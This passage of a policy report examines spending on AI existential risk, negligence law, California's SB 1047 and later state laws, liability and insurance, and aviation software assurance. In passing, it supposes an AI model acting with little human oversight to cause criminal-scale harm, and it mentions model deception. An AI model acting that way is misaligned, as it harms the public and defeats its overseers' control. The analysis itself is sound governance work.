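In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones's paper as bold but questions most of its inputs. He points out that Covid deaths were easy to attribute and the cost of preventing them was well defined, while AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, yet by the estimate he cites, the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on it.

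He also doubts the survey probabilities. People are bad at estimating small chances, tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and give different answers when the wording changes. Jones's random runs don't solve this, because he had to choose the ranges himself. Even averaged over 10 million runs, the result depends on the assumption that the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 percent.

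Lashkari also raises the problem that someone worrying about AI doesn't know which probability to use, unlike a gambler at a roulette wheel. Economists call this ambiguity, and one response is to choose the action that turns out best under the worst plausible assumptions. By that rule, society should spend more than Jones's averages suggest if the worst case is a high risk that money can reduce, but if the worst case is that the money achieves nothing, there is no such reason to spend it.

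Jones's best reply is that a government can make useful decisions without exact numbers. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth $3.3 billion. To justify its cost, a $1 billion programme would need to reduce the risk by only about 1 in 3.3 million. A sceptic about AI could still believe that some programmes reduce it by that much.

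But nobody could measure such a small change, before or after the money was spent. The people running almost any project labeled "safety" could claim that it met the requirement, and an auditor could not refute them. A finance ministry could use the calculation to decide that AI safety deserves billions, but would need other evidence to choose between two research proposals.

### The cost of forgone benefits

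In Jones's model, society spends money on safety while AI development continues unchanged. Lashkari objects that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development itself. The Covid comparison inadvertently supports this objection, because most of the 4 percent was lost output. If AI companies slow down, society also waits longer for cures and higher incomes.

Jones had studied that trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year if all goes well but has a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked what chance people should accept. Jones writes in his summary of the paper that the answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value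 faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less, because people who are already well off would gain little from consuming more and could lose the lives they already enjoy.

The acceptable risk rises again if AI also saves lives. If it would cut death rates in half, even people who gain little from extra consumption should accept a risk of about 25 percent, because they care about their total chance of dying and not whether the cause is cancer or AI. Suppose 1 percent of a population dies each year and a safe AI would halve that. Each year of delay then costs people an extra 0.5 percent chance of death on average. If lives are all that matter, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. (Many of the people AI would save are old, so a count of years of life would set a lower bar.)

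These results come from a model in which society either accepts the risk or goes without the growth. A later forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks. If a pause lets society have most of the benefits a few years later at a lower risk, it has much less reason to accept a high risk now. Gan's model of compute shares reflects the same concern by capping the services that customers lose.

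### Who would pay

A budget of 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Goldman Sachs projects $581 billion of AI-related investment in the United States in 2026, so the safety budget would be more than half as large. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. No developer could pay the full amount Jones proposes, and he doesn't ask one to. He calculates what society should spend, and dividing that total by the number of developers wouldn't show what each one owes.

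A developer that followed its own interests would also spend far too little. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Its shareholders would gain $10 million in expected value, so the company would reject any precaution costing more than that. The same reduction is worth $33 billion to the American public, more than three thousand times as much. Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. The courts' Hand formula for negligence and the nuclear regulators' requirement that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable" both address this by making companies account for harm to others.

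Competition makes the problem worse. Jones told Gilson that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A developer that slows down alone doesn't stop the others, and it may believe it is more careful than they are, so it keeps racing even if it would prefer everyone to slow down.

Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax would treat domestic rivals alike, and more expensive chips would slow development somewhat. But raising $310 billion would require a 53 percent tax even on all AI-related investment in the United States, a much wider base than chips, and that investment would shrink as the tax rose. Jones has also said that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify, which would require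 a rate of about 17 percent on the same base.

A chip tax, like a fixed share of research budgets, doesn't depend on how dangerous a company's models are. A careful developer would also pay as much per chip as a careless one. A government could refund part of the tax to developers that showed their models were safe, but it would then have to judge the evidence.

### What the world spends now

The best current count, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), covers philanthropy. It lists what each large donor gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, which will spend it on catastrophic risks in general, not only on AI. Some money also appears twice, when one fund gives to another. A narrower count by Air Street Press (2025) put the 2025 spending of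 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million.

Manifund's total leaves out what the developers spend themselves, along with most government money. Nobody has published a total for the developers, so the estimate here is a generous guess. Suppose half of OpenAI's $50 billion goes on research compute and 6 percent of that goes to safety, the share that EconoTimes reported for Anthropic. OpenAI would then be spending $1.5 billion on safety compute in 2026. Five developers spending that much would add $7.5 billion, bringing the total with philanthropy to a little over $9 billion, or about 0.03 percent of US GDP. The true figure is probably lower, since few developers have OpenAI's budget.

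Jones's 1 percent of GDP would be more than 30 times that total. His simple rule, with the cost spread properly over ten years, gives about $56 billion a year, still six times the total. But if the risk is 1 percent and spending reduces it as little as he assumes at baseline, even the present spending is too much. The case for a larger budget therefore depends on either a higher risk or the first dollars reducing risk more than he assumes. The second is easy to believe while so few people work on the problem, but it would soon stop being true as spending grew.

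Research alone couldn't absorb budgets of this size. $56 billion a year, divided among the roughly 600 technical AI safety researchers working in 2025, would be more than $90 million each. Most of the money would have to pay for other things, such as securing data centres, preparing for engineered pandemics, or compensating companies and their customers for slower progress.

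## Reasonable care in negligence law and California's SB 1047

Jones weighs the cost of safety to a whole society against the lives it saves. American courts make a similar comparison for a single defendant in negligence cases. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a company whose negligence injures someone has to pay for the damage. The duty to take reasonable care applies to AI developers even without a law specific to AI.

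### The barge and the formula

In January 1944 a tug crew in New York Harbor was moving barges when six of them broke loose and drifted down the river. One, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the bargee who looked after it had left the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

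The companies behind the tug argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. The appeal came before Judge Learned Hand. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reviewed 13 earlier cases about unattended vessels and found no general rule in them. He concluded that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

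B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that hurried crews in a crowded wartime harbour, working through short January days, might well be careless, so it was fair to expect a bargee aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But Hand declined to say whether a bargee also had to stay at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Under his formula, a precaution can be too burdensome to require.

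### The formula applied to an AI safeguard

Suppose a developer could screen all requests to its model for signs that someone is building a biological weapon. Screening would cost $50 million a year, including business lost when it wrongly refuses customers. It would halve the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If each statistical life is valued at $10 million, the loss from the attack would be $100 billion.

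Screening reduces the danger without removing it, so its cost should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. If screening halves the chance of an attack, it breaks even when the yearly chance without it is 1 in 1,000. If that chance is 1 in 500, screening prevents $100 million of expected loss, and the developer owes the precaution. If it is 1 in 5,000, screening prevents only $10 million, and a developer that goes without it isn't negligent.

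Nobody can measure which probability is right, and several years without an attack would be likely under either. In court, each side would hire an expert who favoured the probability that helped its case. The jury would also know that the attack had happened, and hindsight tends to make a disaster look more predictable than it was.

Hand could draw on harbour courts' experience with many barges that had broken loose, but judges have no such record for AI catastrophes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat the compute used to train a model as a sign that harm was foreseeable. That might show which developers should have anticipated harm, but a court couldn't use it to determine whether the chance of harm was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

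As in Jones's calculation, the uncertainty matters less when a safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is enormous. If the same $50 million halved the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the developer would have a duty to spend it if the yearly probability of that catastrophe were above 1 in a million.

### Why common practice is no defence

A developer might reply that its rivals don't screen requests either. Hand considered a similar defence 15 years before the barge case. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The government weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds, but the tugs' owner hadn't supplied radios and the masters' own sets were broken. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast that morning.

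In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radios, although few tug companies supplied them at the time. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and a master could use them to get warnings that were available no other way.

Hand found no custom in the case, because one company did equip its tugs with radios, though people often cite it as if he had overruled a settled custom. Since some owners had thought radios necessary, he was willing to say that they were right and the others too slack. For AI, this means that one developer's use of a safeguard is evidence against every rival that omits it, which should make it harder to compete by skipping safeguards. But a careful developer also raises the standard for itself, so its lawyers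 may advise against trying a safeguard that would be hard to drop later.

### Strict liability

For a few activities, care is no defence. A company that blasts rock has to pay for the damage it causes even if it took every sensible precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts mostly reserve it for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when done carefully.

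If strict liability applied to the screening example, victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer should have spent the $50 million. The developer would owe $100 billion for an attack whether or not it screened requests, so it would want to buy screening whenever it thought the yearly chance of an attack was above 1 in 1,000. The Hand formula gives the same break-even point, but under strict liability the company that knows the model best makes the estimate and pays if it guesses too low.

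Strict liability also covers the risk that remains after reasonable care. Under negligence law, a developer that screens properly owes nothing if an attack happens anyway, so it has little reason to consider whether releasing the model was worth the remaining danger. Strict liability might lead the developer to delay the release or offer the model to fewer customers.

Frontier AI only partly fits the category of activities subject to strict liability. Chatbots are in everyday use, which counts against strict liability. But very few companies train models that could help make weapons, and nobody knows how to make those models reliably safe, which both count in favor. Even if courts extended strict liability to AI, it would give developers a reason to be careful but wouldn't help outsiders tell how much care is enough.

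### What SB 1047 required

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener tried to write reasonable care into a law for frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". If such a risk remained, they couldn't have released the model or used it for anything except training and testing.

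Critical harm meant one of four things that a model caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

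SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer wouldn't have been liable for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol that described its tests. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, matching the industry wouldn't have been a complete defence.

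All four factors concern how a developer behaves, so a court could assess them without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Assessing conduct in this way is probably the most practical way around the gap in the Hand formula. But a company could write an impressive protocol, follow it fully and still release a dangerous model, although the separate ban on unreasonable risk was meant to cover that case.

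The state attorney general could have sued for damages and for penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If the compute cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and then $300 million. These penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

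### The arguments and the veto

Supporters presented the bill as a modest step. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) stressed that the bill no longer contained criminal violations and that a developer would face civil penalties only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat. But a court could order a company to fix an egregious vulnerability before anything went wrong, which it can't do in an ordinary lawsuit for damages. According to Fortune (2024), Bengio called the bill "a positive and reasonable step", and Hinton also backed it.

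Opponents included the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li argued that the bill would harm smaller developers, who were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. The $100 million threshold addresses part of this objection, since few small companies could spend that much on training. But many small companies build on models that large companies release openly, and a large company worried about liability might stop releasing them.

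Critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final text was narrower than this criticism suggests. It covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company wouldn't have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

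The objection to the size threshold has held up well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. They would regulate companies instead of models, for example by covering any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

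Newsom's complaint about context is weaker. The developer of a model that only summarises emails could have shown that the model posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties, so the duty of care would have required little more of the developer, although the paperwork and audits would still have applied. Newsom's best criticisms concern which models the bill covered, not whether reasonable care is a suitable standard for dangerous models.

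### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed a successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exactly a year after the veto. Its findings, which explain the law's purpose, come close to the Asilomar principles, stating that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The phrase does not appear among the duties the law imposes, which are mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents.

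New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, went further by prohibiting developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the prohibition will never apply to anyone.

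| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

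Both laws now in place let each developer write its own standard. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily, while a demanding framework exposes its developer to a fine for falling short. This is close to the self-regulation Hand rejected when he wrote that an industry may never "set its own tests".

Developers still owe ordinary reasonable care. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives victims no right to sue over violations of the act, but it leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. In a negligence case, victims could also use the published frameworks to help show that a developer broke its own rules, or that a rival had considered a safeguard the developer lacked to be necessary.

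### Federal proposals in 2026

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would bring back a duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws.

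The Senate plan would require the developer to show before any harm that it was careful, whereas in a negligence case victims must show afterward that the developer was careless. The effect of overriding state laws depends on how the override is worded. If it covered only statutes like SB 53, victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims. If it also covered those claims, the bill could remove the negligence standard of care while creating its own.

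Other proposals focus on lawsuits. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

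Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### A flexible standard that works slowly

The reasonable care standard has an advantage over any fixed share of compute or money because it changes as knowledge grows. When radios became cheap, tug owners had to carry them, even though no legislature had set a date. If researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, courts could expect developers to use it soon afterwards. The standard also requires more care from a company whose models could help make weapons than from one whose models recommend songs.

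But this flexibility leaves developers unsure how much care they owe until a court decides. Hand ruled on the *Anna C* three years after it sank, and on the lost coal barges more than four years after the gale. By the time a court ruled on a frontier model, the developer would probably have replaced it several times.

Victims must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which is hard if a criminal used several models along with published research. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make their models' actions traceable. The main weakness of negligence law is that courts usually act only after harm has occurred. The bill would have let them act before a disaster, but the governor vetoed it.

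### Harm beyond what a company can pay

The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less when the harm exceeds its assets. Suppose the developer in the screening example is worth $20 billion and faces strict liability, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 500. Screening would save the public $100 million in expected loss. Shareholders can lose no more than $20 billion, so screening would save them only $20 million, and they would rather not spend the $50 million it costs.

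SB 1047 would have let courts collect from affiliated companies if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. That would have stopped a developer from hiding its assets, but those assets could still be too small to cover the harm. Even a developer worth $1 trillion could pay only 1% of a $100 trillion loss.

If a catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue. Liability therefore gives a developer no reason to prevent such a catastrophe, except where the same safeguards also prevent smaller harms. Rules that apply before release, such as the outside testing in Amodei's proposed legislation, don't depend on anyone being able to sue afterward.

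### Compulsory insurance

One proposed fix is to require developers to carry liability insurance. In the example, $30 billion of cover would bring the money at risk to $50 billion. Screening would then save the company and its insurer a combined $50 million a year, just enough to cover its cost. The insurer could charge developers that screen a lower premium, or refuse to cover those that don't. As an outside party with its own money at stake, it would also have a reason to inspect the model before release.

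However, insurers would have to set a premium without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. At 1 in 500 a year, the expected annual payout on $30 billion of cover is $60 million, and at 1 in 5,000 it is $6 million. Insurers normally rely on past claims and spread their losses across many customers. But AI catastrophes have no claims record, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers might refuse to cover the largest harms or demand a cap. The United States requires nuclear plants to carry insurance but also limits the industry's total liability for an accident, so the public bears any loss above the limit.

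These are good reasons to doubt that insurance could cover a catastrophe, but they are weaker objections to requiring moderate cover, which would at least pay for smaller disasters and give someone outside the company a reason to check its safeguards.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to make developers pay for the risk of harms too large to compensate afterwards. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for the danger it created as well as the harm done.

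Suppose a weakness in a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year. The same weakness causes a smaller accident about once every 20 years. To make the developer pay for the whole risk, courts would have to add about $2 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. The developer could avoid those added damages by fixing the weakness, so it would have a reason to prevent even a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue.

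American law makes such awards difficult. Punitive damages in California require malice, oppression or fraud, and SB 1047 would have kept that rule. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the accident did $10 million of damage, a ninefold award would be $90 million, less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires. SB 1047's penalties were a limited alternative, since they also applied to violations that threatened public safety but had not yet caused harm.

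Large awards could also discourage honest reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on developers to report their own serious incidents, and a company that expects a report to cost it $2 billion has reason to investigate and record less. Courts could reduce the award for prompt reporting, though that would weaken the deterrent. Courts would still need an estimate of the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $200 million instead of $2 billion, and a single accident would provide little evidence of which figure was correct.

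## Civil aviation: failure-rate targets and design assurance levels

Aviation regulators judge a manufacturer's care before an aircraft carries its first passenger, whereas courts usually judge a company's care after someone has been hurt. The regulators use a numerical scale, and the worse the effect of a failure would be, the rarer the manufacturer must show it to be.

### The scale of failures

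The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Engineers first list the failure conditions, such as a loss of all hydraulic power, then classify each one by the effect it would have on the aircraft and the people aboard.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability allowed per flight hour |
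|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious injuries to a few people, at most one of them fatal | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

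The allowed probability of a failure falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity from minor to catastrophic. This keeps expected loss roughly equal across the two most severe classes, hazardous and catastrophic. A hazardous failure that kills one person and a catastrophic one that kills 100 would each cause an average of one death per 10 million flight hours if they occurred as often as the rules allow. But the classes are coarse, so a failure that would kill 500 people has the same limit as one that would kill 20.

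The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, could be catastrophic. Designers therefore use backups. If three independent pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion. The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one burst pipe could disable all three pumps, the FAA treats their loss as a single failure.

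A backup may also have failed weeks ago without anyone noticing. The FAA wants designers to eliminate such hidden failures where they can, and otherwise to limit how long they last. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

### Where one in a billion comes from

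British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA's history, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. All the systems together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

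1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figures ever since.

All three inputs are round guesses. If an airliner had 300 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, the same limit for each would allow three times as many accidents. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts instead from the 1970s rate of about four accidents per million hours. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours. Regulators reduced this to one per 10 million because they wanted flying to become safer. Both accounts reach the same target, but Vertical's includes a fourfold improvement.

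*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates how small the probability is with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. A failure with a probability of 1 in a billion per hour has about a 10 percent chance of happening even once in that fleet, which implies about 100 million flight hours. If all 100 catastrophic conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet could expect ten accidents. The FAA cautions that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It also won't accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

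The limit looks reasonable by cost-benefit standards, although nobody derived it that way. If an accident killed 200 people, valued at $10 million each, the remaining expected loss from all 100 conditions at the limit would be $200 per flight hour, or $1 per passenger, so further precautions would have to be very cheap to be worthwhile. Unlike Hand's formula for negligence, though, the limit doesn't depend on what precautions cost, so a manufacturer that finds them too expensive can't build the aircraft.

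### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a hydraulic system because they know how often its parts break. Software doesn't wear out. Any fault in it is present from the first flight and takes effect when a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Running identical copies on three computers doesn't protect against the fault, because every copy contains it.

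That leaves testing, but a billion hours is about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times as strict, a 1 in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that met this target would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

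Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how much confidence a perfect test record should give. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier view of its reliability. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After a year of testing (8,760 hours) without a failure, it has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through the next ten-hour flight without one, but only about a 1 in 114,000 chance of getting through the next billion hours. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

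Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

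Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions produce. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are harder to handle and different teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and acknowledged that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But the result of such a test depends on whether the simulator and the program that checks the software's output are correct. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their basic message still held.

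### Levels A to E

Manufacturers can't measure such a low failure rate in software, so regulators accept evidence of how carefully the manufacturer developed it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published with its European counterpart. Its five design assurance levels set how rigorous the evidence must be, and the level depends on the worst failure condition that the software could cause or contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives for the manufacturer to meet, some of them "with independence". When an objective involves checking work, this means that someone other than the developer does the checking.

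| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

DO-178C leaves most of the reasoning behind these lists unstated, but Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed it in *Explicate '78*. At level D, the manufacturer must show that the software's requirements match those of the aircraft system and that the finished program meets them. It must also plan the work, control versions and run quality assurance. At level C, it must also check the steps in between, including the detailed requirements, the architecture and the source code. Level B also requires it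 to check that the design suits the computer it will run on and can be verified, and calls for much more independent checking.

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, both about checking. One covers machine code that engineers can't trace back to the source code, and the other covers testing. Suppose a program should push the aircraft's nose down only if three conditions hold: the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At level C, one test in which all three hold would be enough, because it runs the instruction that lowers the nose. Level B also requires a test in which the program doesn't lower the nose.

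At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. If the programmer had forgotten the flaps, the level B tests could miss the mistake, but the level A tests would catch it. A decision with ten conditions can be tested this way with as few as 11 tests, instead of the 1,024 it would take to try every combination.

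None of this gives a failure rate for the software. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting one from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The allowed probability of a failure condition falls 10,000-fold from major to catastrophic, while the number of objectives rises from 62 to 71. Nobody has shown that the nine added objectives and the extra independence make software 10,000 times as reliable.

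Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the aviation position under the earlier DO-178B as requiring a very low probability of failure, which nobody can prove, so that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this a caricature. Others accepted the arithmetic but concluded that regulators were right not to demand a proof that nobody could supply.

Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful, because the public then knows what it is accepting. Regulators could then openly set a less strict target for a new system, at least at first. They also suggested that careful development is better treated as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all, because it is a poor guide to how often a faulty program would fail.

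A manufacturer's track record isn't enough evidence either. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92 percent, which is far too low for software whose failure could crash an airliner.

### The safety record

The system has worked very well. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasted two hours, those flights totalled about 80 million hours, with one fatal accident per 11 or 12 million hours. That is roughly a tenth of the rate that the British regulators had assumed for severe accidents. Their target would have allowed about eight accidents from aircraft systems alone over the same hours.

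Aviation's safety gains aren't due to certification alone, because training, air traffic control, weather forecasting and accident investigation have improved too. The software's record is more direct evidence. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reported that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, though investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, where the program correctly followed a specification that was wrong.

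Rushby conceded that although the practices are effective, "we do not really know why". They might work because of the objectives themselves, or because the manufacturers are experienced and cautious and rarely change much at once. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the method, because another industry could adopt the 71 objectives without acquiring that experience and caution.

Reliable public figures for certification's share of an airliner's development cost are hard to find. A single percentage would mean little because the effort depends on the assurance level, and an entertainment system at level E has no objectives to meet. Holloway and Graydon mention anecdotal reports that the effort needed for approval also varies, and suspect that some assessors demand more proof than others that the documents are complete and correct. They add that assigning software too high a level wastes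 money. Manufacturers therefore have a legitimate reason to argue for a lower level, but they are also tempted to argue for one that is too low.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. MCAS acted when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It relied on a single sensor for the angle.

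On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew switched off the motor it used. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX.

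The MCAS software did what its requirements specified. Level A tests would have shown that it responded correctly to a steep angle reading, but not that the reading was accurate. Boeing had made the mistake earlier, when it classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major instead of catastrophic.

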